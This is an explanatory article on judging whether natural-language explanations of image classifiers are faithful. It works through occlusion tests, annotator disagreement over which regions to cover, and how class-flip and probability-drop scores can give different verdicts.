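# Testing explanations of image classifiers by covering the regions they cite

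## Image classifiers, explanations in words, and faithfulness

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "lakeside", "wall clock" or "pomeranian". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled pictures, so nobody has to write rules for telling a lake from a clock. Given a new picture, the network computes a raw score (a logit) for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The prediction is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the standard photo collection in this field, has a thousand classes, so the predicted class may have a probability of 0.96 or only 0.04.

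An image classifier's probabilities come without reasons. A natural-language explanation is a text that states why a model gave a particular output. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that writes such texts for an existing classifier. In one example, the text attributes a "lakeside" prediction to water in the lower half of the image, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom. Heatmaps, an older and more common kind of explanation, colour each pixel by its importance to the prediction. Words can specify details that a heatmap leaves unclear. *FLEX* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2019) points out that when a heatmap highlights a bird's head, the viewer still can't tell whether the beak's shape, the beak's colour or the ring around the eye mattered.

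One way to check the lakeside text is to cover the water, run the classifier again, and see whether it still predicts "lakeside". This is worth doing because a sentence can describe the picture correctly but be wrong about how the network classified it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "bathroom", and a captioning program given the same photograph writes that there is a sink next to a toilet. The caption is correct and sounds like a reason for the classification, but the network may have responded to the tiles, the mirror, or the flat white light of estate agents' photographs. The captioning program has no information about what the network responded to, so it would have written the same caption if the network had predicted "kitchen".

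Wojciechowski and colleagues report a similar case in their appendix. They ran two older text generators on the same images as their own system. For one image, the classifier predicted "cradle". The first generator produced text saying that there is a bathroom in the image "because there is a sink and a toilet", and the second generated a caption about a black and white photo of a guitar case. Neither text can be the reason for the classifier's prediction, whatever the image shows.

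The standard terms for the difference come from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Its plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either quality without the other. To show the danger of one that is plausible but unfaithful, they describe a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast; the judge would be better off with no explanation.

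Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked ten people, half of them experts on explainable AI, to rate texts from one to five. The captions scored 4.32 for being easy to understand and 2.08 for being convincing, while the texts from the new system scored 3.71 and 3.07. Captions may therefore be less plausible than this literature suggests when it describes them, as it usually does, as "plausible but unfaithful". The raters also reported how well they understood how the decision was made, but Wojciechowski and colleagues rightly caution that these answers record a subjective impression and do not measure faithfulness.

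Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's text measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, however carefully one words the question. To tell by reading that an explanation matched the network's reasoning, a person would already have to know that reasoning, and then would not need the explanation. Comparing the text with a "correct" explanation written by a person has the same problem, because that explanation records what a person would have relied on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the case of a network that detects cows by the grass they stand on. An explanation that cites the grass would be right, but it would fail any comparison with human answers.

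Testing whether an explanation helps people make better decisions also doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model used.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the explanation reflect the decision process, from causal faithfulness, which also requires that the prediction depend on the explanation, as when a language model reasons in writing before it answers. A text produced after an image classifier has finished can only be faithful in the explanatory sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter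 of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, because any explanation short enough to be useful is an approximation, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails.

If reading an explanation can't establish its faithfulness, testing it requires intervening on the model or its input. An explanation that cites the water implies that the prediction should weaken without it, so an experimenter can remove the water and check. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, but anyone can record how its outputs change. However, Jacovi and Goldberg note that erasure tests of this kind assume that the parts of an input contribute to the decision independently of one another, an assumption they do not themselves endorse.

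### Necessity and sufficiency

Evidence is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if removing everything else leaves the prediction unchanged. Neither property implies the other. For example, if a photograph shows a toilet and a bathtub, and either alone is enough for the classifier to predict "bathroom", then each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

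Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, make this precise for images. Every pixel is either visible, with its original value, or masked, with a substitute value. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the class stays the same when only those pixels are visible, and a necessary explanation if the class changes when only those pixels are masked. In both cases the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition. Without this requirement, the whole image would always count as a sufficient explanation, and usually as a necessary one, since masking all of it usually changes the class. A complete explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. Work on medical imaging uses the same notions, for example *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*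 (2026).

Their washbasin example shows how much these notions can differ. The network, a ResNet50, classified the full photograph as "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was sufficient to keep "washbasin" narrowly in first place, but with a probability of only 0.04. The complete set was larger and gave a probability of 0.757, higher than the full image did. With that set masked, the network predicted "toilet seat" from the remaining pixels, so the rest of the room contained evidence for a different class.

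Sufficient sets tend to be small, averaging about 4% of the image across three networks with the search tool that Kelly and Chockler used. They can also be fragile. In a photograph of a ladybug, a few pixels were enough for the prediction "ladybug", but adding a few more from the same photograph (the paper gives ten in one place and twenty in another) changed it to "eft", a young newt. The prediction for the full photograph was again "ladybug". Showing a classifier more of the true picture can therefore make its prediction wrong, so a successful test with one set of pixels visible doesn't guarantee success with a slightly larger set.

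Research on text classification has graded versions of both ideas. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and proposed two scores for the passages that a model cites as its own reasons. Write p for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, x for the full text and r for the cited passages. Then:

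comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

The first score corresponds to necessity. A high value means that the model lost confidence when the cited passages were removed. A negative value means that it became more confident, which would be odd if those passages were the reason for its prediction. Despite the second score's name, a low value is better, because it means that the passages alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text. On images, the covering test gives the first score for a cited region instead of cited passages. Its reverse, the highlighting test, keeps only the cited region and gives the second score.

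These scores mean little by themselves, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored words picked at random. On film reviews, the words ranked highest by LIME, a well-known explanation method, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, averaged over selections of increasing size. Random words scored 0.058 and 0.330. Since removing any words had some effect, the evidence for LIME is the difference between its scores and those of random words. *ERASER* dealt only with passages copied from the input. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) later extended both scores to free-text explanations in tasks that combine images and language.

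### Covering parts of an image before 2024

Psychologists and neuroscientists simplified pictures to study recognition long before researchers used the method on neural networks. The best-known early use on a network is in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which describes a test of whether a classifier identifies the object in a photograph or relies only on its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and recorded, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the label became "tennis ball".

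In a second picture, of a car, the strongest response in the network's upper layers was to the lettering on the car, but the prediction worsened most when the square covered a wheel. A strong response to a region therefore doesn't show that the output depends on that region, and one has to cover the region to find out.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tested which parts of a photograph are sufficient for a network to classify it correctly. They removed objects from photographs of places one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the classification failed. The remaining objects were roughly the minimum the network needed. In bedrooms, they included the bed in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

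These experiments used covering to explore. It became a test of explanations once there were competing heatmaps to compare. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced regions of an image with random pixels, one at a time, in the order a heatmap ranked them. They replaced 100 small squares in all, or 15.7% of the picture. After each step they measured how far the class's score had fallen, and they averaged the falls over the steps and over 5,040 images. A heatmap that put the important regions first would produce an early, steep decline. They also tested a random order for comparison, and on one of three image collections an established type of heatmap did worse than the random order.

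Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the test into a search for the smallest region whose deletion destroys the prediction, or the smallest region that is enough to preserve it. They also covered part of an image to check another method's heatmap, which had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. Obscuring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850. Petsiuk and colleagues then gave the gradual procedure the form many later papers use, with one score for deleting the important pixels and another for inserting them.

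All of this work concerned heatmaps, where the explanation is itself a set of pixels. *FLEX*, short for Faithful Linguistic Explanations, extended it to explanations in words. Wickramanayake and colleagues had noticed that an earlier system gave the same sentence about black streaks on the crown for two photographs of a sparrow species, although the streaks were not visible in one of them. FLEX first finds the internal features that most influence the prediction. It then links each feature to the word that most often accompanies it in human descriptions, and trains a text generator to favour those words.

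To show why this was needed, they used a photograph of a cardinal, which people recognise by its black cheek patch. Covering the cheek patch lowered the network's probability for "Cardinal" from 0.9583 to 0.7742, while covering the crown lowered it to 0.6731. The network therefore seems to have depended more on the crown, and "crown" is among the words that FLEX linked to the network's features.

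This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one bird. The prediction did not change in either case, because the class kept a probability above one half and so remained the highest. The paper also does not give the sizes of the two covered patches, and a larger patch might lower the probability more wherever it was placed. Wickramanayake and colleagues did not score their explanations by covering regions. They used a heatmap to find the body part behind each prediction and counted how many of the words for that part appeared in the generated text. FLEX scored 17.85 on bird photographs, against 15.67 and 15.02 for two earlier systems. But the heatmap method weighs the network's features in much the same way as FLEX does, so the comparison favours FLEX.

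Covering had not yet become a routine test for explanations in words, for a practical reason. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, observe that tests designed for heatmaps need a direct link from the explanation to parts of the input, which free text lacks. When the input is also text, researchers can sometimes test the explanation without that link. Atanasova and colleagues built new inputs from the explanations and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. In a commonsense task, it changed for between 23% and 40% of explanations, depending on the model. For a photograph, somebody has to decide which pixels "water in the lower half" refers to. In 2024, Wojciechowski and colleagues had human annotators read each explanation and cover what it cited with white rectangles.

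## From the explanation's words to covered regions

Some words in the 2024 explanations had technical meanings that no annotator could have guessed. For example, "lower half" can mean the lower two thirds of the image. Tracing an explanation back to the network helps show how this happened.

### How the 2024 system writes an explanation

Wojciechowski and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet18, the smallest member of a widely used family of image classifiers. It classified only 41.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but the study did not aim for high accuracy. This type of network has layers of filters, which researchers often call neurons. Each filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Its outputs form an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter responds.

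The system begins by finding the neurons that contributed most to the prediction. For this it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron's share of the score is its relevance. A neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

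R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i, and j runs over the neurons in the next layer. The contribution z_ij is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to neuron j, and k runs over all the neurons that feed into neuron j.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives input from two others. The first has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6 to the neuron's input. The second has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2. They therefore receive 6/8 and 2/8 of the neuron's relevance, or 4.5 and 1.5. These shares add up to 6, so no relevance is lost on the way back.

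Bach and colleagues used the method to show how much single pixels contributed. Wojciechowski and colleagues stopped at the neurons and kept the ten with the highest relevance. They did not report what share of the total relevance those ten had.

The next step is to put each neuron into words, and here the system relies on a program called MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022). MILAN collects the 15 images that excite the neuron most and marks the regions where it responds. A captioning network then writes a phrase for what these regions have in common. It learned to do this from about 60,000 human descriptions of some 20,000 neurons in seven other networks. To avoid bland phrases, MILAN scores each candidate description d of the marked regions E by

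log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

and picks the highest. The subtracted term counts against phrases that people would use for almost any neuron.

A MILAN phrase therefore describes what the neuron responded to in 15 other images, which may differ from what it responded to in the photograph the annotator sees.

The position, by contrast, comes from that photograph. The system takes the neuron's activation map, keeps the places where the activation exceeds half of its maximum, and divides the map into a three-by-three grid of cells with names such as "top-left corner", "left" and "bottom". It then merges cells to keep the list short. If a neuron is active in all three top cells, the position becomes "entire top". If it is active in all of the middle and bottom rows, the position becomes "lower half", although those six cells make up two thirds of the image. "Upper half" covers the top and middle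 rows, so the two halves overlap in the middle row.

When more than six cells are active, the position becomes "entire image". The rules also include the name "perimeter" for the eight cells around the centre. However, a neuron that responds in only those eight cells exceeds the six-cell limit, so its position also becomes "entire image".

Finally, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turns the list of phrases and positions into a paragraph. The prompt contains one worked example, with phrases such as "The ocean", "Grass", "The color red" and "Dogs and guinea pig". It instructs GPT-4 to favour readability, combine similar items, shorten the positions or omit them if they are too long, and drop neurons that do not fit the class. The list omits the relevance scores, so neither the prompt nor the resulting text shows which of the ten neurons mattered most.

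Each of these steps can introduce errors. Wojciechowski and colleagues had non-experts compare the lists with the finished texts. The raters found that 8% of GPT-4's texts added information that was not in the list and 44% left out something important. When GPT-4 merged positions, they judged the result correct in 82% of cases. In the rest, an annotator who followed the text carefully may have covered the wrong place. Llama 3 70B, an open model, merged positions equally well, but the raters found unsupported information in 46% of its texts.

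The phrases are probably a weaker point. Wojciechowski and colleagues argue that the captioning step does not harm faithfulness as long as its output is good enough. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested how good it is by giving each phrase to an image generator and checking whether the neuron responded more strongly to the generated pictures than to ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is chance. For 50 neurons near the output of a ResNet18, MILAN's phrases averaged 0.61, while two rival methods both averaged 0.93.

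MILAN often wrote phrases like "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases are of little use to an image generator, which probably lowered MILAN's score. They are also of little use to an annotator who has to cover the cited region with a white rectangle.

### Two systems for comparison

Annotators also covered images according to texts from two older systems. One is Show, Attend and Tell, a captioning program that Xu and colleagues published in 2015. The other is MILAN, whose captioning network is a modified version of that program, so the two differ mainly in their input. Show, Attend and Tell gets the photograph, while MILAN gets the regions that excite a neuron.

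The other is NLX-GPT (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022). Given an image and a question, it generates an answer and a reason for it as one text, in a style learned from human-written explanations. Sammani and colleagues objected to earlier systems that used one network to answer and a second to explain, because the explanation was then unconnected to the reasoning behind the answer. The same objection applies when NLX-GPT is used to explain a ResNet18, because NLX-GPT is then the second network.

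A user can supply another model's answer and let NLX-GPT write only the reason. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not say whether they did this, and their examples suggest they did not. In two of their three examples, NLX-GPT explained a class that the ResNet18 had not predicted. It explained "bathroom" for an image that the classifier had labelled "cradle", and "mountain" for one labelled "volcano".

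For the volcano image, the caption described a mountain range in a cloudy sky, and NLX-GPT's explanation was that there is a large mountain in the background. The 2024 system's explanation is several times as long. It cites elements of nature in the lower half, a "gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava" at the left, centre, right and bottom, and items with curved and straight features, also in the lower half.

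An annotator can cover the mountain that the two short texts cite in seconds. The texts give no grid positions, but anyone can find a mountain in a photograph. If the mountain is the volcano, covering it hides the object the class is named after, and the prediction may well change, even though neither system had any information about what the classifier relied on. The long text requires the annotator to make several decisions.

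### The annotators' task

Annotators were told to cover the reasons for the classifier's decision with any number of white rectangles, as long as they covered no more than half of the image in total. If that was not enough to cover all the reasons, they were to do their best to cover "the most important information". They also marked regions for the highlighting test.

Some limit on the area is sensible, because covering the whole photograph will change almost any prediction, whatever the text says. But with a limit, a person must choose which regions to cover, and the texts give no basis for this because GPT-4 wrote them without the relevance scores. A later system, *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), also selects influential neurons by relevance and has a language model describe them, but it passes the scores to the language model. Its text for a photograph of an American chameleon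 attributes 40.62% to "lizards", 21.29% to green leaves or stems and 8.60% to the rough, scaly texture of the skin. The percentages for the five concepts in the text add up to exactly 100, so they are shares among those five, not of everything the network used. Still, someone who had to cover "the most important information" would know to start with the lizard.

Without scores, the annotators had to decide for themselves what was important. They also knew the predicted class, because the explanations begin by naming it. Someone who reads that the model classified an image as "lakeside" already has an opinion about what makes a lakeside, and will probably count the lake as most important whether or not the network relied on it most. This brings human judgement back into a test meant to avoid it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading also applies here.

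The instruction also does not specify whether to cover the thing the text mentions or the position the text gives for it, how closely a rectangle should fit, or what to do when the thing is not in the picture.

### The lakeside explanation on the grid

The full "lakeside" text cites four things: water in the lower half and the bottom-right corner, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom-left corner and bottom, and "items with straight features" at the left, bottom-left corner and bottom. If these positions have the meanings defined in the system's rules, they fill the grid as follows.

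| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | mountains | mountains | mountains |
| Middle row | water, mountains, straight features | water, mountains | water, mountains |
| Bottom row | water, walkways, straight features | water, walkways, straight features | water |

Every cell contains at least one thing the explanation cites. The water alone takes up six of the nine cells, which is more than the annotator may cover. GPT-4 could rephrase positions, so its "lower half" may not always match the rule, but the ordinary meaning doesn't help much because an upper half and a lower half still add up to the whole image.

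Most annotators would cover just the water, not entire cells. Someone who takes "lower half" literally might leave water above the middle of the picture uncovered. The neuron may have responded there, though, since the middle row of the grid begins a third of the way down.

Suppose the water fills the bottom half of the photograph, the mountains fill a quarter of it, and a walkway runs out over the water. One annotator covers all the water, including the walkway, which uses up the whole allowance. Another tries to include everything on the list, so they cover the mountains and use the remaining quarter on the walkway and the water around it. Both have followed the instruction, but only half of the area each covered was also covered by the other. If the classifier relied on the open water, the first version will probably change the prediction, but the second may not.

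The two annotators would also have to decide about the volcanoes, which may not exist, and the straight features. The positions of the straight features include both walkway cells, so perhaps they are the edges of the walkways, but they could also be the shoreline or a railing.

### Phrases that don't point to a region

The phrase "straight features" occurs in four of the six full explanations that Wojciechowski and colleagues print, for a lakeside, a cradle, a volcano and a library. In a library, nearly everything has straight edges. An edge also has no area, so the annotator has to choose between covering a thin strip along it and covering the whole object it belongs to. A strip would remove very little, and a white rectangle would add four new straight edges to the picture.

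Phrases such as "throughout the image" conflict with the rule that at most 50% of the picture may be covered. The explanation for a photograph of a coral reef, for example, cites aquatic life throughout the image and water covering all of it. A neuron gets the position "entire image" only if it is active in at least seven of the nine cells, or 78% of the picture. More than a third of the area of those cells must therefore stay visible, even if the annotator covers nothing else.

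*PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024), a collection of chest X-rays, uses a different convention for this problem. Radiologists drew boxes around what each sentence of a report describes, but were told to draw none for a diffuse finding if the boxes would cover more than half of the image. Of the 7,037 positive findings, 11.7% had no box. The covering test uses the same threshold, but its annotators in 2024 had to mark a partial region in such cases.

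If a text cites "the color green", the annotator must decide whether to cover one lawn or every leaf. Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022) faced this choice in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, for which workers outlined the part of a photograph that contains the answer to a question. For properties such as the colour of clothes, they told workers to mark every region that would lead to the answer, not just the smallest sufficient one. That rule is right for a test of necessity, because one remaining patch of green might be enough for the network. The 2024 instruction contains no such rule. White poses a separate problem, because a white rectangle over a white background changes nothing.

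Relations are even harder to translate into regions to cover. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without animals nearby. The response is on the grass, so a grid position would refer to the grass, but covering the animals could stop the response just as well. The coral reef text similarly cites "items that are connected", and one could remove a connection by hiding either item or only the place where they touch. *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (2025) provides some evidence that relations cause trouble in practice. It compares the region a question refers to with the region that contains the answer, and finds that the two can differ when the question is about how things are related or where they are. For example, if someone asks what is next to the lamp, the question refers to the lamp and the answer lies beside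 it.

Some things the text cites are not in the photograph. This is expected when the words come from 15 other images, and it may be more common when the classifier is wrong, as this one was more than half the time. The "gusher of water" in the volcano text is probably an example, and GPT-4 seems to have added the lava to account for the mismatch. An "indent in an hourglass shape" appears in the texts for both a wall clock and a cradle, so the phrase may describe a more general curve.

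MILAN's known mistakes are of this kind. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that a person described as "sea life" and MILAN described as "Similar color patterns". That neuron belongs to a different network, but the coral reef text also cites "similar color patterns", explaining that they are common in coral reefs. If the neuron behind that phrase also detects sea life, a more accurate phrase would have directed the annotator to the fish.

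Kůr and colleagues give the clearest example. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant neuron had a description along the lines of wooden sticks arranged in parallel. There were no sticks, and the neuron had responded to the French fries. Their system therefore has the language model look at the photograph and the activation map and choose between four possibilities:

- The thing itself is in the highlighted region.
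- Something there looks similar, as the fries do.
- The thing is absent but often occurs together with what is there, as sand does with camels.
- The thing is not present in any form, in which case the model is to treat it as irrelevant to the prediction.

The last rule is questionable, because the relevance calculation selected the neuron for its influence on the prediction. But distinguishing the cases is useful. For the fries, it replaces a misleading noun with one that a person can find in the picture.

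The annotators of 2024 had no such help. When an explanation cited wooden sticks in a picture of a cheeseburger, they could cover nothing, cover whatever looked most like sticks, or go by the stated position. Going by position is sometimes practical. The wall clock text puts the hourglass indent at the centre, right, bottom and bottom-right corner, and these four cells make up 44% of the image, which is within the limit. But if the prediction then changes, the text gets credit for locating the region correctly even though it used the wrong word for what was there. The covering test checks the location an explanation gives, and it can only check what the explanation says is there if the annotator uses the noun to find the region.

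### How far people agree on regions

Having several people cover the same images and comparing the results could show how much these choices matter. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not report how well people agreed in the covering test, or how many people covered each image. The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 that they report, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, measures agreement only on ratings of the texts for fluency, plausibility and overall quality.

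The best recent evidence on regions comes from photography. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to mark the parts of a photograph that explain why a composition label, such as "diagonal" or "symmetric", applies to it. All three had formal training in art or design and more than five years of professional experience. They worked independently on the same 1,327 tasks, each consisting of a photograph and a label. To compare two marked regions A and B, Dadras and colleagues used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

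Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 0 when the regions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. The two imaginary annotators of the lakeside photograph would score 0.5. The experts' mean score over all pairs was 0.74, with large differences between labels.

| Label | Tasks | Mean pairwise Dice | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thirds | 125 | 0.95 | the subject alone, or with its surroundings |
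| Center | 311 | 0.84 | the main subject, or a larger central structure |
| Triangle | 171 | 0.83 | the things that form the triangle, or the area inside it |
| Symmetric | 99 | 0.82 | one side, both sides, or what joins them |
| Vertical | 66 | 0.66 | whole structures, or their most upright parts |
| Horizontal | 211 | 0.64 | above the dividing line, or below it |
| Curved | 92 | 0.61 | the curve itself, or a wider area around it |
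| Diagonal | 189 | 0.60 | one side of a slanted boundary, or the other |
| Pattern | 63 | 0.53 | some of the repeated units, or all of them |

Agreement was highest for labels that depend on a single subject in a particular place, such as the rule of thirds, which puts the subject off-centre. It was lowest for labels that resemble the vague phrases in the 2024 explanations. "Pattern" is close to "similar color patterns", and "vertical", "horizontal" and "diagonal" are all, in a sense, straight features.

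In some disagreements, one expert marked the sky and another the ground to indicate the same horizon. In 51% of the "horizontal" tasks, swapping the inside and outside of at least one expert's region improved the match. With such swaps, the average overlap with the majority view for this label rises to 0.95. Dadras and colleagues reasonably treat this as agreement about the composition. But in a covering test the two experts would disagree completely, because one would hide the sky and the other the ground.

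These experts marked regions for a label rather than a text, so their agreement is only a rough guide to what the annotators of 2024 would have achieved. A text with positions gives more guidance than a single word, but it usually cites several things, and annotators must choose among them to stay within the area limit, which the experts did not have to do. The experts also had written definitions of every label, and software that suggested regions when they clicked on the photograph. On the 615 tasks where none of them altered the suggested shapes, their mean Dice score was 0.86, against 0.64 on the other 712. The easier photographs probably needed fewer changes, but Dadras and colleagues can't rule out that the shared suggestions made the experts' agreement look higher than it was.

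The labels affected which regions the experts marked. When a photograph had more than one label, the regions marked for different labels had a mean Dice score of only 0.37, so the experts were not simply outlining the main object each time. Removing the marked regions also lowered a classifier's score for the label more than removing random regions of the same size, so the marked regions were at least somewhat relevant to what the classifier uses.

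*PadChest-GR* is closer to the covering test in one respect, because its radiologists drew rectangles for whole sentences. Two radiologists boxed each finding independently, and Coelho de Castro and colleagues measured their agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area that the two sets of boxes cover. The median IoU was 0.530, which is equivalent to 0.69 on the more lenient Dice score. Some radiologists drew many small boxes around scattered spots where others drew one large box around the affected area. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025) likewise notes that radiologists differ considerably in how tightly they box the same diffuse finding. So even specialists working with a familiar kind of image and a sentence written by another specialist agree roughly as much as the photography experts did.

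Two further studies suggest that how closely people's boxes match depends on what they have to mark. Annotators drew boxes around faces and hands in *ChildGaze* (2026), a collection of recordings of children working together. The mean IoU was 0.89 for children's faces but only 0.66 and 0.69 for their left and right hands, which are smaller and often partly hidden. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), people boxed the evidence for an answer on document pages and reached a mean IoU of 0.50. Unlike marking a face, marking evidence requires people to decide what counts as evidence, and so does the covering test.

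When two people mark different regions, one region often lies inside the other. Chen and colleagues found that this was typical among their workers, even after removing questions whose answers were ambiguous or had no region. They kept the larger outline. In a covering test, such differences would mostly affect how much of the surroundings is covered along with the cited thing. Choosing the mountains instead of the water is more serious, because it tests a different part of the explanation.

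Careless differences between annotators partly cancel out in an average over many images, but a shared habit biases the average. If most annotators handle a vague phrase by covering the main object in the photograph, the prediction will tend to change for vague explanations too, and these explanations will look more faithful than they are. Measuring agreement between annotators would not reveal this habit, because annotators who all cover the main object agree with each other.

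## Re-classifying the covered image: class flips and probability drops

After an annotator has drawn the rectangles, the rest of the test is mechanical. A mask m records the cited region, with the value 1 for every pixel inside it and 0 for every other pixel. Let x be the original image and w an all-white image of the same size. Then:

covered image = (1 − m)x + mw

highlighted image = mx + (1 − m)w

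The formulas apply to each pixel separately. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a grey pixel has the value 0.4. If the pixel is inside the cited region, it becomes 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 1 = 1, or white, in the covered image and stays at 0.4 in the highlighted image. If it is outside, it stays at 0.4 in the covered image and becomes white in the highlighted image. If the cited region takes up 30% of the photograph, covering hides that 30% and highlighting hides the other 70%.

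Cropping can change these percentages. PyTorch's *resnet18* page, which documents the ResNet18 in a widely used software library, describes shrinking a photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and then keeping only the central 224-by-224-pixel square. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, this crop discards about 42% of the area. An annotator who covers half of such a photograph may therefore cover from 13% to 87% of what the classifier receives. Wojciechowski and colleagues do not say whether their annotators worked on full or cropped photographs.

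### Two ways to score the change

The classifier processes the altered image and returns a new set of probabilities. Let c be the class that it predicted for the original image, p(x) the probability of c for the original and p(x′) the probability of c for the altered image. For N images:

flip rate = (number of images whose predicted class is no longer c) / N

mean probability drop = (1/N) Σ [p(x) − p(x′)]

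As with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, high values are good in the covering test and low values in the highlighting test.

Both measures use the class the network originally predicted, whether or not it was correct. This is the right choice for a test of faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should cite the region that caused the error. If covering that region makes the network switch to the correct class, this still counts as a flip.

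Other studies use the same two measures under different names. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores that DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text are probability drops. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same names for scores that depend only on whether the prediction changes. A comprehensiveness of 0.6 can therefore mean that the probability fell by 0.6 on average or that 60% of the predictions changed. Lower sufficiency is better when it measures a probability drop, but higher is better in the 2026 version, which counts the predictions that stay the same.

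The three invented images in the table show how far class flips and probability drops can diverge. The rival is the class other than c with the highest probability after covering.

| Image | Probability of c before | Probability of c after | Rival after | Flip? | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | yes | 0.45 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.50 | at most 0.20 | no | 0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.25 | yes | 0.06 |

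The flip rate for these images is 2/3 and the mean drop is 0.32. Images A and B have the same drop, but only A flips. Image C flips although its probability hardly changes, because another class was close enough to overtake it. The explanation for C therefore succeeds by the flip measure while the one for B fails, even though B's explanation is much better than C's when measured by probability drop.

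The difference arises because a flip depends on two classes and a drop on only one. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, criticise existing measures for ignoring similar classes. They give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The blue body is evidence for both species, so covering it could lower the probabilities of both without showing why the network chose one over the other. They propose to measure the relative drop, where d is the class most similar to c:

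relative drop = (drop in the probability of c) − (drop in the probability of d)

The label flips when some class d overtakes class c, which happens exactly when the relative drop is larger than the lead c had over d before covering. If the rival of image C started at 0.20 and rose to 0.25, the lead was 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and the relative drop is 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11, which is just enough for a flip. If the rival of image B rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the relative drop is 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63, far less than the lead of 0.93.

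The choice of measure affected the results in *Finer-CAM*. Zhang and colleagues hid the 5% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest in images from CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. The relative drop was 0.101 for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 0.112 for their improved version of it. A conventional deletion score, which tracks only the predicted class, was 0.024 for both. The relative drop favours the improved version because they designed that version to find differences between similar classes, but the deletion score could not have detected such an improvement.

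### Dependence on the starting confidence

A probability can't fall below zero, so the largest possible drop is the starting probability. Image C could have lost at most 0.30, however good its explanation was. A class keeps first place as long as its probability is above one half, so image B had to lose at least 0.45 before a flip was possible. Higher starting confidence therefore allows a larger drop but makes a flip harder.

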